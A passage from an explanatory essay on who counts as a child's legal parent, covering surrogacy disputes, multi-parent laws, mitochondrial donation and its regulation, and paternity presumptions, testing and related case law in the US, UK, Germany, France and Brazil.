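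The drawback is that a surrogate who never wanted to be a parent remains one for months, while the people looking after the baby wait for legal authority. If she refuses consent, a court cannot make the order, even if the child has always lived with the intended parents. The family court can still decide where the child lives. The lawyer quoted in Above the Law's *Surrogate tries to keep baby* (2017) explains that judges base that decision on the child's best interests, sometimes choosing the surrogate and sometimes the intended parents. British judges therefore use Kennard's best-interests test to decide who cares for a child, but they don't use it to decide who the mother is.

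### Three or more parents

In 2013 California's legislature allowed judges to recognise more than two parents if recognising only two would harm the child. The court had refused to recognise a third parent in the Calverts' case. Since 2017 Ontario has allowed up to four people, including the one who will give birth, to become a child's parents without going to court if they all agree to it in writing before conception.

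When the law recognises more than two parents, a child need not lose someone who is raising her because of a two-parent limit. But more people must then agree about schools and medical treatment, and disputes are more complicated if they separate. Ontario reduces that risk by requiring the adults to plan together in advance. This requirement would not have helped in 1990, because Johnson and the Calverts had never planned to share a child and had stopped cooperating.

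### One birth under six rules

Suppose Dana donates an egg, Ben supplies the sperm, and Ruth carries the embryo as a surrogate. Ben and his wife Alice plan to raise the child. Dana and Ruth don't want to be parents.

| Rule | Who is the mother? |
|---|---|
| Genetics | Dana, unless she has given up her rights |
| Birth, with a later transfer | Ruth at first, then Alice if a court makes a parental order |
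| Intention, only to break a tie between the genetic and birth mothers | No clear answer, as neither Dana nor Ruth planned to raise the child |
| Intention as a source of parenthood in itself | Alice |
| The child's best interests | Unknown until a judge has heard the evidence |
| More than two parents | Alice, or both Alice and Ruth if they and Ben agreed to this before conception |

If all four adults keep to the plan, most of these rules can eventually make Alice the mother, though some take longer and need more paperwork. The rules differ more when somebody backs out. If Ruth decides to keep the baby, the British rule protects her by leaving her as the mother, while the intention rule, as extended in the Buzzancas' case, favours Alice. If Alice and Ben separate and neither wants the baby, the intention rule protects Ruth by holding them responsible, while the British rule leaves her with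 a mother's duties.

### Surrogacy across borders in 2025 and 2026

Who counts as a child's legal mother can depend on where the child is born. McKenna West, a surrogate from Alaska, was carrying a Los Angeles couple's genetic child, who had a serious heart defect. In June 2026 a California court recognised the couple as the parents, according to PBA's *Custody fight erupts after surrogate refused to get abortion*. West went to Dallas to give birth in August. KRGV's *Baby at center of surrogacy rights case is born in Dallas* explains that Texas family law recognises a woman who gives birth there as the child's legal mother.

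West accused the couple of trying to force her to have an abortion and of planning to refuse the baby treatment. They denied forcing an abortion, and their lawyer said they had agreed to heart surgery immediately (Ma, 2026, *Parental rights battle in Dallas could deter surrogacy in Texas*). In September a Texas judge ruled against West (Langford, 2026, *Surrogate isn’t the parent of the child she carried, Texas rules*), and the state's Supreme Court let the couple take the baby to Los Angeles. The US Supreme Court then declined to block the California judgment (Ardary, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to intervene in surrogate custody dispute*).

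Lawyers had told Ma that a victory for West could weaken abortion clauses in surrogacy contracts. Such clauses were never very secure. In the Calverts' contract, the parties gave the couple the right to decide on an abortion, but also acknowledged that a pregnant woman has an absolute right to decide for herself and that any promise to give up that right is unenforceable.

Other American states have recently made surrogacy easier. Massachusetts has had clear rules for recognising intended parents since January 2025. Michigan used to treat paid surrogacy as a crime but began to allow it in April 2025. However, *Why abortion opponents are turning their attention to banning surrogacy* (Luthra, 2026) describes a campaign against it. The Texas Tribune reported that the Texas Republican Party's 2026 platform would bar foreign nationals from using commercial surrogacy and IVF.

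Italy has banned surrogacy since 2004, and in December 2024 it extended the ban to citizens who use a surrogate abroad. They now risk up to two years in prison and a fine of up to €1 million, even if surrogacy is legal in the country where they use it. In 2025 Reem Alsalem, the United Nations special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, called for a worldwide ban on surrogacy in all its forms. She argued that it is exploitative and treats women and children as commodities, concerns that Johnson had also raised. A ban may reduce the number of disputed births, but it doesn't settle who the parents are when a child is born anyway.

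In 2023, the law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland proposed making intended parents the legal parents from birth if everyone had completed checks, counselling and legal advice before conception. The surrogate could object until six weeks after the birth. Parliament has not enacted this "New Pathway", which would not cover surrogacy abroad. On 7 September 2026, members of Parliament debated a petition from Adam Frisby, whose daughter was born to a surrogate in Connecticut. An American court order had put Frisby and his partner on the birth certificate, but British law still required them to apply for a parental order. Stop Surrogacy Now UK presents that requirement as a safeguard for the child in *What the Surrogacy Petition Debate really told us* (2026). Iliadou (2026) argues in *Surrogacy reform and the cross-border dimension* that Britain could improve coordination and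 safeguarding in international cases even without changing the law.

### Clinic mix-ups

When a clinic transfers the wrong embryo, two women may each have planned to raise a child, with no agreement between them. The genetic rule favours the woman whose egg the clinic used, and the birth rule favours the woman who was pregnant. Their intentions don't settle which of them is the mother, because one meant to raise a child from that embryo and the other meant to raise the child she was carrying.

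A California appeals court decided a similar case, *Robert B. v. Susan B.*, in 2003. A clinic had made embryos for Robert and his wife from his sperm and donor eggs, and mistakenly gave some to Susan, a single woman. The court held that Robert was the father and Susan the mother. Robert's wife had planned to raise a child from those embryos, just as Luanne Buzzanca had planned to raise Jaycee, but she had no claim because she had neither supplied the egg nor given birth.

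More recent mix-ups have had different outcomes. Krystena Murray gave birth in Georgia in December 2023 to a boy who was not genetically hers, and gave him up when he was five months old, after his genetic parents sued for custody. In Florida, Tiffany Score and Steven Mills will keep permanent custody of a daughter who is not genetically related to them, according to Dallas Express' *Florida Couple To Retain Custody Of Child After IVF Mix-Up* (2026). They found her genetic parents through DNA testing and reached an agreement that those parents will stay involved in her life.

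## How much DNA makes someone a genetic parent?

Judges in disputes over surrogacy and egg donation could assume that each child came from one woman's egg. Mitochondrial donation, which Britain legalised in 2015, combines the nucleus of one woman's egg with the rest of another's. If the genetic mother is the woman who supplied the egg, both women now have a claim to be the genetic mother, so a concept that came from splitting "mother" has itself split.

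### One egg from two women

Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy, and they have their own DNA. Nearly all of a person's DNA is in the cell nucleus and comes from both parents, but mitochondrial DNA comes only from the mother. An egg contains a few hundred thousand copies of it. A sperm brings very few, and the fertilised egg destroys them.

Faults in mitochondrial DNA can cause blindness, muscle weakness or fatal heart disease, and there is no cure. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in 5,000 births is affected. Some women have the fault in only some copies of their mitochondrial DNA. The proportion of faulty copies varies widely between their eggs, so a clinic can test their embryos and choose one with few. This rarely works for a woman with a high proportion,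 and never if all her copies are faulty. She could avoid passing on the disease by using a donated egg, but the child would then have none of her DNA. Mitochondrial donation is for women who want a healthy child who is also genetically related to them.

Doctors in Newcastle, who received Britain's first licence in 2017, use *pronuclear transfer*:

1. They collect eggs from the patient and from a donor, usually freezing the patient's eggs until the donor's are ready.
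2. They inject a sperm into each egg, normally using the same man's sperm for both women's eggs.
3. Within 8 to 13 hours, each fertilised egg contains two pronuclei, one holding the egg's nuclear DNA and the other the sperm's. An embryologist removes both from the donor's egg.
4. The embryologist moves the patient's two pronuclei into the donor's emptied egg.
5. The embryo grows for five or six days before doctors transfer it to the patient's uterus or freeze it.

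*Maternal spindle transfer* takes place before fertilisation, when the chromosomes of a mature egg are attached to a structure called the spindle. *Emerging therapeutic strategies for mitochondrial DNA-related diseases* describes how embryologists move the patient's spindle, with its chromosomes, into a donor egg whose own spindle has been removed, and then add sperm. This avoids dismantling fertilised eggs, which matters to people who believe that human life deserves protection from fertilisation onwards.

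Either way, the child has nuclear DNA from the intended mother and father and mitochondrial DNA from the donor. A little of the intended mother's mitochondrial DNA is usually carried over too. Newspapers often call these children "three-parent babies". According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Three-Person IVF*, others prefer the term "three-person IVF" because it does not confuse biological with social parenthood.

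### How large is the donor's share?

BioNews, a newsletter on fertility and genetics, gives the donor's contribution as approximately 0.1%. The NHS's Genomics Education Programme attributes 99.9% of the child's DNA to the parents and 0.01% to the donor, which leaves 0.09% unaccounted for. The answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Mitochondrial DNA | Nuclear DNA | Donor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
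| Distinct base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) | 16,569 | about 3 billion | 0.0006% |
| Protein-coding genes | 13 | about 20,000 | 0.07% |
| All mitochondrial genes against protein-coding nuclear genes | 37 | about 20,000 | 0.2% |
| All DNA in a cell with 1,000 mitochondrial copies | 17 million base pairs | about 6 billion | 0.3% |
| All DNA in a newly fertilised egg with 200,000 copies | 3.3 billion base pairs | about 6 billion | 36% |

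People often compare the 37 mitochondrial genes with 20,000 nuclear genes, but the two figures cover different kinds of genes. The 37 include 13 genes that carry instructions for proteins and 24 that make RNA molecules that help build those proteins. The 20,000 figure leaves out the nuclear genes that do similar work to those 24.

The last two rows count every copy of the DNA. A cell has two sets of nuclear DNA but may have hundreds or thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA, so the donor's share differs between tissues. The 36% falls as the early embryo grows, because the embryo copies its nuclear DNA at every division but only shares out the mitochondria it already has.

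The donor's contribution can also last longer than the mother's. A woman's share of her descendants' nuclear DNA halves on average with each generation, to about 0.1% after ten. But mitochondrial DNA passes from mother to daughter almost unchanged, so the descendants of a girl born after this treatment would still have the donor's in an unbroken female line.

None of these figures measures how much difference the donor makes. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' 2012 report *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* points out that if the donor is a close relative of the patient on her mother's side, the child could receive effectively the same mitochondrial DNA as the patient's, without the fault.

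### How Britain decided

In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit such techniques later, and in 2010 researchers at Newcastle asked them to use it. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* (2015) describes what followed. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics, convened an expert panel that reviewed the science three times between 2011 and 2014. The panel found no evidence that either technique was unsafe, but wanted further experiments before anyone was treated. In 2012 the HFEA also ran workshops, focus groups and an open questionnaire, and found overall support for treatment under careful regulation.

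The Nuffield Council, an independent body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology, reached a similar conclusion the same year. It judged the techniques ethical if research showed they were likely to be safe and effective and if families received full information and support. It also advised against requiring donors to be identifiable to the people born from their donations, as it recalls in *Draft regulations on mitochondrial replacement techniques echo Council*.

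People also disagreed about whether this was germline therapy, which makes genetic changes that later generations can inherit. Some British researchers had argued in 2008 that "no genome is being modified" because doctors replace whole mitochondria. The council used the term anyway, since girls born after the treatment would pass the donor's mitochondria to their children. The council's usage is more informative, because someone worried about future generations needs to know whether those generations will inherit the change, regardless of how doctors made it.

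The Department of Health consulted on draft regulations in 2014 and received 1,857 responses. Of these, 1,541 simply supported or opposed the treatment, many prompted by organised campaigns. Most of the 316 people and organisations that addressed the details agreed with the draft, but they split evenly over whether a child should be able to learn the donor's identity. The House of Lords approved the regulations by 280 votes to 48, according to BioNews' *UK mitochondrial donation regulations introduced*, and they came into force on 29 October 2015.

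Under *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015*, the mitochondrial donor does not count as someone "whose gametes were used to create" the embryo, although doctors did use her egg. Because of this legal fiction, she can't rely on the donation to apply for a parental order after a surrogacy, and she can't withdraw her consent once the patient's nuclear DNA is in her egg. British law already treated the woman who gives birth, not the donor, as the legal mother.

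The child may ask the HFEA for the donor's screening results, her personal and family medical history, and anything she has written about herself to be shared with the child. The HFEA must not identify the donor or other children born from her donations, whereas people conceived from ordinary egg donation can learn the donor's identity as adults. It also does not check whether the child might be related to a future spouse through the donor, because the regulations treat the child and donor as unrelated.

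### Share, cause and traits

The Department of Health justified the difference by saying that mitochondrial DNA powers cells but has no influence on a child's physical characteristics or personality, which come solely from nuclear DNA. That claim is too strong, because a fault in mitochondrial DNA can blind someone, which is the sort of harm that led Parliament to permit the treatment. Hyslop and colleagues also cite experiments in which giving mice another strain's mitochondrial DNA affected their physical performance, cognition, metabolism or lifespan. They add that ordinary human reproduction often combines nuclear and mitochondrial DNA from different ancestries, with no sign of harm. The Department could more carefully have said that one healthy donor's mitochondria will probably work about as well as another's, so the child will not inherit the donor's looks or temperament.

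Even that version gives only a weak reason to conceal the mitochondrial donor's identity. The Nuffield Council discussed two Canadian women seeking information about the sperm donors who had helped to conceive them. It observed that they could have learned about their own genes from a test, but they wanted to know about the men's lives and families. Someone could want to know the same about a mitochondrial donor. A critic quoted in BioNews' *Mitochondrial DNA donors granted anonymity in draft legislation* argued that children born from mitochondrial donation should not be denied knowledge of their genetic heritage. Some families will know the donor anyway. In three of the Newcastle treatments, she was a relative of the patient's male partner.

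A minimum share of DNA would be the simplest test of genetic parenthood, but somebody would first have to choose among ways of measuring that share whose results differ by a factor of about 60,000. Even then, the share alone wouldn't be enough to identify a parent. A mother's identical twin has as much DNA in common with the child as the mother does, but she is the child's aunt because none of the child's DNA came from her.

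This suggests that a parent must have helped cause the child to exist. The donor did, but so did the embryologist, and Justice Kennard pointed out that the surrogate in the Calverts' case did too. One could restrict the test to people whose own egg or sperm became part of the child. The donor then qualifies easily, since nearly all the material of the child's first cell came from her. This is a better argument for calling her a parent than any percentage of DNA.

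Testing for influence on traits excludes the donor more convincingly, but that test isn't sufficient on its own either. An embryologist who edited an embryo's genes to change its eye colour would influence its traits without becoming its parent. The Department's decision makes most sense if a genetic parent must both contribute part of the first cell and pass on their own inherited traits through it. The woman who supplied the nucleus does both, while the donor only contributes part of the cell.

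The regulations distinguish two kinds of DNA, so nobody had to set a percentage. But that distinction would not settle who counts as a parent if doctors learned to replace a single chromosome. One copy of chromosome 21, the smallest, makes up less than 1% of the DNA in a nucleus but contains more than 200 genes. The donor of that chromosome might well pass on some of her traits, so lawmakers would have to decide how many traits, or which ones, make someone a parent.

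### The Newcastle results

By 1 July 2025, the HFEA (2025) had approved treatment for 35 patients, considering each case separately. That month, Hyslop and colleagues reported on the 25 who had begun treatment. Doctors injected sperm into eggs from 22 of them, and 19 of those women had fertilised eggs suitable for pronuclear transfer. Eight became pregnant. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including identical twins, and the eighth was still pregnant.

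The standard blood test, which can miss levels below 3%, detected no faulty mitochondrial DNA in five of the babies. The other three had 5%, 12% and 16%. These levels were well below those at which symptoms become likely, but higher than expected. The team had tested embryos that were unsuitable for treatment, and these contained 1.2% on average and never more than 3.9%. The mother's mitochondrial DNA may have multiplied faster than the donor's after the transfer, or become concentrated in the cells that formed the baby.

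Either process would mean that the procedure doesn't fix the donor's share of the child's mitochondrial DNA. In a trial outside Britain that used spindle transfer to treat infertility, one of six babies had inherited between 40% and 60% of its mitochondrial DNA from the intended mother and the rest from the donor.

*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported that all eight Newcastle babies were healthy at birth and developing normally. One later had high blood fat levels and an abnormal heart rhythm, both of which responded to treatment. Another had a form of epilepsy that stopped without treatment. Eight children are too few to show whether the procedure contributed to either problem, especially as conventional IVF is also associated with more heart defects. Hyslop and colleagues describe the procedure as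 a way to reduce the risk of disease, which is more cautious than the regulations' aim of preventing transmission.

### Australia, the United States and clinics elsewhere

Australia permitted both techniques in 2022 under Maeve's Law. Its researchers need separate licences for preclinical work, clinical training and a pilot trial. Monash University's *The mitoHOPE Program begins pre-clinical research in mitochondrial donation* reports that they received the first licence in November 2025 and began practising spindle transfer on donated eggs. Monash University's *Progress*, updated in August 2026, estimates that the first patients will join the trial in the second half of 2027. Unlike British law, Australian law will let people born from the treatment learn the donor's identity once they are 18.

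*Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility* (Macintosh, 2026) explains that a US clinic needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before trying the procedure on patients. Since 2015 Congress has repeatedly used spending laws to stop the FDA from considering applications that involve heritable changes to embryos. John Zhang, a New York doctor, used spindle transfer for a baby born in 2016 and completed the treatment in Mexico. The FDA later told his clinic to stop advertising the technique, according to BioEdge's *New York doctor told to stop marketing 3-person IVF technique*. These restrictions leave the donor's status undecided, though she could at least argue that she is a natural parent under the Ohio judge's rule, which gives that status to the people who supply the egg and sperm.

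Clinics in the Bahamas, the Philippines, Albania and Ukraine now advertise mitochondrial donation as a way to improve older women's chances with IVF. BioNews' *Concerns raised over fertility clinics advertising mitochondrial donation* gives a price of more than £5,000 per embryo transfer, and cites an investigation in *Nature* that found no high-quality studies to justify this use. The BioNews article also reports "at least eight" healthy British births from the technique.

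### Treating a child or choosing one

Mitochondrial donation is a treatment for the child, as supporters often describe it, only if the same child would otherwise have existed with the disease. Philosophers distinguish *qualitative identity*, which means having the same characteristics, from *numerical identity*, which means being the same individual. A baby who has heart surgery is still the same baby with some characteristics changed, whereas a couple who wait a month and conceive from a different egg have a different child.

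The Nuffield Council's working group thought that escaping a serious disease might change someone's life so much that they could be called "a different person". This is a poor test of whether someone is literally the same person, because curing a newborn might change the rest of its life just as much. The philosophers Anthony Wrigley, Stephen Wilkinson and John Appleby argued in 2015 that whether a different person is born depends on the technique. In their view, pronuclear transfer is a form of therapy because it modifies an existing embryo, while spindle transfer influences which child comes into existence because it is done before fertilisation, when there is no embryo to treat.

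Their distinction assumes that the embryo's identity follows its nuclear DNA. If it followed the rest of the cell, pronuclear transfer would give the donor's embryo a new nucleus. The timing of fertilisation also affects which embryo is created. The Newcastle team usually froze a patient's eggs and fertilised them only when a donor's eggs were available. Without the programme, the couple would almost certainly have conceived from a different egg and sperm, if at all. So even if pronuclear transfer treats an existing embryo, the programme still influences which embryo that is.

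The Nuffield Council concluded that a change of identity, in either sense, does not by itself make the procedure right or wrong. It proposed asking whether the treatment protects the child's "open future", meaning the freedom to choose among different ways of life. The bioethicist Annelien Bredenoord, whose work the council drew on, argued that changing a harmful mitochondrial gene affects a future person's identity as much as changing a nuclear one. If she is right, identity can't justify the legal distinction between the two kinds of DNA. The distinction could still make sense for parenthood, because someone can contribute something that shapes a child's life without becoming a parent.

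If the programme does determine which child exists, it has not spared that child a life with the disease, because without the programme that child would never have been born. The main benefit is then to the parents. They could have had a child free of the disease by using a donated egg, but the mother would have had no genetic link to that child. Parliament's reason for permitting the procedure was therefore good only if a link through nuclear DNA is worth having.

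## Who is the father when a DNA test contradicts the law?

Many men, like the women who choose mitochondrial donation, want a genetic link with their children, but until the twentieth century men could not check whether they had one. The law presumed that a married woman's husband was the father of her children. Paternity tests made it possible to prove in court that a wife had conceived with another man. Unlike IVF, the tests created no new kind of parent, but judges now had to decide what purpose the presumption served.

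### What the presumption protected

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael H. v. Gerald D.* (1989), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that rebutting the presumption of paternity under English common law required proof that the husband was incapable of fathering a child or had no access to his wife when she conceived. According to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, proving a lack of access meant showing that the husband had been out of the kingdom, "beyond the four seas", for more than nine months. A husband who was in York when his wife conceived in London was therefore still presumed to be the father. Neither spouse could testify about whether they had been together.

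Scalia thought the main reason for these restrictions was a reluctance to declare children illegitimate, which would stop them inheriting and probably leave them dependent on the state. Lawmakers also wanted to keep the peace within families. Justice William Brennan noted in his dissent that California's courts had originally justified the presumption on a third ground, that nobody could prove who the biological father was. The same courts kept the presumption after tests became reliable, but said its main purpose was to preserve the family. This suggests that it had never been only a guess about biology.

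### From blood groups to a probability

Courts began to use blood groups in the 1920s, but these could only rule a man out, because millions of other men would also have a compatible group. If the mother has group A and the child has group B, the child must have inherited B from the father, which a man with group O cannot pass on. Tests excluded Charlie Chaplin in this way in the 1940s, but a California jury still found that he was the father of Joan Barry's daughter, and an appeal court let the verdict stand.

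In the 1970s laboratories added tissue types, the markers that transplant doctors try to match between donor and recipient, to paternity tests. These markers vary so much between people that a match was real evidence that a man was the father. Alec Jeffreys developed DNA profiling in England in 1984. In its first legal case, a year later, it showed that a boy from Ghana was the son of the woman he wanted to live with in Britain.

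Modern tests examine about twenty places in the DNA where a short sequence repeats a number of times that varies from person to person. Suppose at one of them the mother's two copies have 7 and 9 repeats, and the child's have 9 and 11. The 9 came from the mother, so the father passed on the 11. The tested man has 8 and 11, so he would pass on the 11 half the time. If 10% of the copies in the population have 11 repeats, a man picked at random would pass one on 10% of the time. The child's result is therefore 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 times as likely if the tested man is the father as if a random man is. This ratio is the *paternity index*. Laboratories multiply the indices from different places, so indices of 5, 4 and 10 would give a combined index of 200.

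To turn the index into a probability, we also need a *prior probability*, which is how likely the man was to be the father on the other evidence. Multiplying the prior odds by the index gives the new odds. If the man had an even chance before the test, an index of 5 makes the odds 5 to 1, or 83%. If he was one of ten equally likely men, his prior odds were 1 to 9, and the same index makes them 5 to 9, or 36%.

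| Paternity index | Prior of 50% | Prior of 10% | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 36% | 5% |
| 51 | 98% | 85% | 34% |
| 1 million | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.99% |

Laboratories usually assume a prior of 50% by convention, not because of evidence about the people involved. With that prior, the second row matches the 1981 test in Michael H.'s case, and the third matches a recent German one. Changing the prior would greatly alter the older result but have almost no effect on the newer one. The index also assumes that any other candidate is unrelated to the tested man. His brother is much more likely to match than a stranger, and an identical twin matches on every marker.

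### How often is the husband not the father?

The presumption was usually right about biology. The Belgian geneticist Maarten Larmuseau studied 513 pairs of men from the Low Countries who, according to family records, shared an ancestor in the male line. A son inherits his father's Y chromosome almost unchanged, so the Y chromosomes of each pair should match. If they didn't, at least one recorded father in the line was not the biological father, and Larmuseau tested other relatives to find out when the break had occurred. IFLScience's *DNA Study Reveals Five Centuries of European Extramarital Sex* gives an average rate of 1.6%, ranging from 0.4% to 6% depending on social circumstances. The rate was highest among poor families in crowded cities in the late nineteenth century. Even at 1.6% per generation, a male line of ten generations has about a 15% chance of at least one break.

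The method cannot detect an affair with the husband's brother, who has the same Y chromosome, and it may mistake an unrecorded adoption for an affair. But family records go back to a time before modern contraceptives, which may bias present-day figures, according to Larmuseau, Matthijs and Wenseleers (2016).

Researchers can also test fathers and sons directly. *Ancestral Stories of Ghanaian Bimoba Reflect Millennia-Old Genetic Lineages* reports that 8 of 116 father-son pairs (6.9%) did not match. As a check, the researchers tested 27 mothers, and one did not match her son. A mislabelled sample or an informal adoption could explain that mismatch, but adultery could not. Some of the eight mismatches between fathers and sons may have the same causes.

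Much higher figures often come from laboratories whose customers already have doubts. Suppose 200 of 10,000 fathers, or 2%, are not the biological father. If half of those 200 become suspicious and order a test, along with 245 (2.5%) of the other 9,800, the laboratory tests 345 men and finds that 100 of them, or 29%, are not the father. That figure is correct for the laboratory's customers but is a poor estimate for fathers in general. The blog post *The cuckoldry rate in complex agricultural societies is probably ~1%* compares the popular figure of 10% to the myth that people use only 10% of their brains.

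In some societies, many men openly raise children who are not genetically theirs. The Conversation's *The deep evolutionary links between monogamy and fatherhood are more complicated* describes the Himba, cattle herders in southern Africa, whose norms forbid a man to favour his genetic children over others born to his wife. A man gains prestige by treating them all fairly. The Himba therefore define fatherhood by family norms, even though they know that a woman's husband is often not the biological father of her children.

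### Michael H. v. Gerald D.

Carole D. married Gerald D. in 1976. Two years later she began an affair with a neighbour, Michael H., and in May 1981 she gave birth to a daughter, Victoria. The birth certificate named Gerald as the father, and he always treated Victoria as his child. That October, blood tests gave a 98.07% probability that Michael was Victoria's father. Over the next three years Carole and Victoria lived at different times with Michael, with Gerald and with a third man. Victoria called Michael "Daddy", and he helped support her. In June 1984 Carole went back to Gerald, and they later had two more children.

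Michael had sued in 1982 to be declared Victoria's father and allowed to visit her. California law conclusively presumed that the child of a wife living with her husband was a child of the marriage, unless the husband was impotent or sterile. The husband could rebut this presumption with blood tests within two years of the birth, and so could the wife if the biological father had formally acknowledged the child. Michael and Victoria had no such right, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four.

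Scalia, whose opinion had the support of four justices, held that the presumption was only worded like a rule of evidence. In his view, California had decided that when a couple were raising a child together, it generally did not matter whether another man was the biological father, so a hearing to establish that would achieve nothing. Michael could win only if the Constitution protected his relationship with Victoria. Scalia thought it protected only interests that American society had traditionally protected, and he found no case in which a state had given parental rights to a man in Michael's position against the wishes of a married couple.

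Justice John Paul Stevens cast the fifth vote for a different reason. He was willing to assume that Michael had a protected interest, but thought the trial judge had already given him a fair chance to seek visits as someone interested in the child's welfare. Brennan called this "wishful thinking", because California's courts did not allow such visits once the presumption had defeated a man's claim to be the father.

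Brennan also pointed out that California did consider biology when the husband was infertile, when the spouses lived apart, and when the husband himself said that he was not the father. Brennan wanted Michael to have a hearing on paternity, after which a judge could still refuse visits if they would harm Victoria. Justice Byron White added that protecting a child from illegitimacy was a strange reason to turn away a man who wanted to be her father. The law also could not spare Gerald a painful discovery, since he already knew about the affair.

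Scalia was right that a legislature can define fatherhood without reference to genes, as adoption laws do. But Brennan's examples show that California had done so only in part. Gerald had two years in which he could use a blood test to end his legal fatherhood of Victoria, but Michael was never allowed to use one to establish that he was her father. The law protected the marriage and the husband's choice, and Victoria's legal relationship with a father was secure only if Gerald wanted to keep it.

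Victoria's representative had asked that she be allowed to keep both men as fathers. Scalia replied that California law, "like nature itself, makes no provision for dual fatherhood". A child has only one genetic father, but a legislature can recognise any number of legal fathers, and California's later allowed judges to recognise more than two parents.

### Time limits and release from support

After this decision, each state remained free to decide who could challenge a husband's paternity and for how long. A 2002 model law from the Uniform Law Commission set a general limit of two years from the birth. It made an exception if the couple had neither lived together nor had sex around the time of conception and the husband had never treated the child as his own. Texas allows four years.

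A short time limit for challenging paternity gives the child a settled father, but a man may not learn until years later that he is not the biological father. Some states therefore have separate laws that release him from child support. Since 2006, Florida has let a man ask a court to end his paternity if he has new evidence and a DNA test that excludes him. He cannot do so if, after learning the truth, he promised in writing to support the child. If he succeeds, he owes no future support and loses his rights to custody and visits, but he does not get back what he has already paid.

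Laws that release a man from legal fatherhood after a DNA test are fair to a husband whose wife deceived him, but the child, who deceived no one, loses a father. Unless somebody finds the biological father and establishes his paternity, nobody replaces the lost support. The case for release is stronger when the man has hardly known the child than when he has raised her for ten years.

France limits both paternity tests and their legal effect. A test requires a court order, and anyone who seeks one privately risks a €3,750 fine. Once a child's official father has acted as her father for five years after her birth or after he formally recognized her, only the public prosecutor can contest his paternity. The five-year rule protects an existing relationship, while the ban on private tests also protects men who have never acted as fathers. The ban also keeps families from learning something that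 might not change the child's legal position.

German law separates the question of who the genetic father is from the question of who the legal father is. According to the advice site betanet (2026), the father, mother and child can each require the other two to take part in a genetic test, with no time limit. The result alone does not change who the legal father is. Someone must bring a separate claim to do that, usually within two years of learning of the facts that cast doubt on his paternity.

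### Germany's race for paternity

The German claim used to fail if the legal father already had a family relationship with the child. Two men could therefore end up competing to become the legal father first, as in the case behind the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 9 April 2024* (2024). A man lived with his girlfriend until shortly after she gave birth to their son in 2020. In June he formally acknowledged the boy, but she refused the consent he needed. In July he asked a court to declare him the father. In August her new partner acknowledged the boy with her consent and became the legal father.

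A DNA test put the probability that the first man was the biological father at 99.9999%, and the family court ruled for him. The appeal court reversed the ruling because, by the time it heard the case, the new partner had formed a family relationship with the boy. The biological father had acted first but lost, partly because the proceedings gave the new partner time to become the boy's father in practice.

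The Federal Constitutional Court held that a man who conceives a child through sex with the mother is always a parent under the constitution, whether or not he is the legal father. He must have an effective way of becoming the legal father, though he need not win every dispute. The court also abandoned its earlier view that only two people could hold the constitutional right to raise a child. It warned that more parents may mean more conflict, and that the state may find it harder to tell which of them has neglected the child. But it attributed these problems to giving every parent full powers, and said that parliament could recognise three legal parents with different rights, but did not have to.

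Parliament kept the limit of two. Its answer, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung des Urteils des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zur Vaterschaftsanfechtung* (2026), came into force on 1 April 2026 and changed the rules in several ways:

- While a court is considering one man's claim to be the father, another man cannot normally become the legal father by acknowledging the child. He can do so only before that court, with a genetic test showing that the child is his.
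- A biological father can now challenge a legal father who has a family relationship with the child if he has one too, if he lost one through no fault of his own, or if he seriously tried to form one. He can also do so if refusing him would be grossly unfair.
- He still fails if the child's welfare requires the legal father to remain.
- If he loses and the legal father's relationship with the child later ends, he can try again after two to four years, depending on the child's age.
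- An adult child can veto his challenge.

The man in the 2020 case would probably have won under these rules, because he applied to the court before his rival acknowledged the boy. Michael H. would have had a chance because he had lived with Victoria, but Gerald could have argued that her welfare required him to remain her legal father. The man who lost would not have been a legal parent.

At a parliamentary hearing in January 2026, Scheliha objected that the bill gave too much weight to the genetic tie and too little to how far the man had taken responsibility for the child. The exceptions partly address this, because a test alone doesn't override an established family. They do count a man's attempts to form a relationship, which seems right if the mother prevented one.

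Under the same Act, nobody can contest motherhood. German law makes the woman who gives birth the mother, even if another woman supplied the egg. So although a DNA test can help a man become a legal parent, a genetic mother who did not give birth cannot use one to challenge the legal status of the woman who did.

### Two fathers in Brazil

Brazil's supreme court, the Supremo Tribunal Federal, ruled in 2016 that the law can recognise both a social and a biological father. In the case, *Recurso Extraordinário 898.060*, a woman had grown up with a registered father who was not her biological father, and she wanted the law to recognise the biological one as well. The biological father argued that social fatherhood should prevail over genes, which would have freed him of any duty to her.

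Justice Luiz Fux, who wrote the leading opinion, said that Brazilian courts had long recognised social fatherhood from three signs: the child uses the man's name, he treats her as his child, and the community sees her as his. DNA tests had since given biology more importance. Fux saw no need to choose between a social and a biological father if recognising both was best for the child, and he cited Louisiana, whose courts had developed a doctrine of "dual paternity" since the 1980s. The court ruled that a person who has a social father, registered or not, can also have a biological father recognised in law.

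Under this approach, a man cannot refuse to care for his child because another man already does. Victoria could have kept both Gerald and Michael as legal fathers. But Brazil's constitution also requires adult children to support their parents in old age or need, so someone with two legal fathers may have to support both, including one who did nothing for her until a court made him.

### Consumer tests and anonymous donors

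Courts and legislatures can restrict who may request a paternity test, but many people now learn by accident who their biological father is. Companies such as 23andMe, which had about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, compare each customer's DNA with other customers' and list likely relatives. Half-siblings share about 25% of their DNA and first cousins about 12.5%. A woman curious about her ancestry may find a half-brother she had never heard of. French law forbids these tests, but people in France can order them from abroad.

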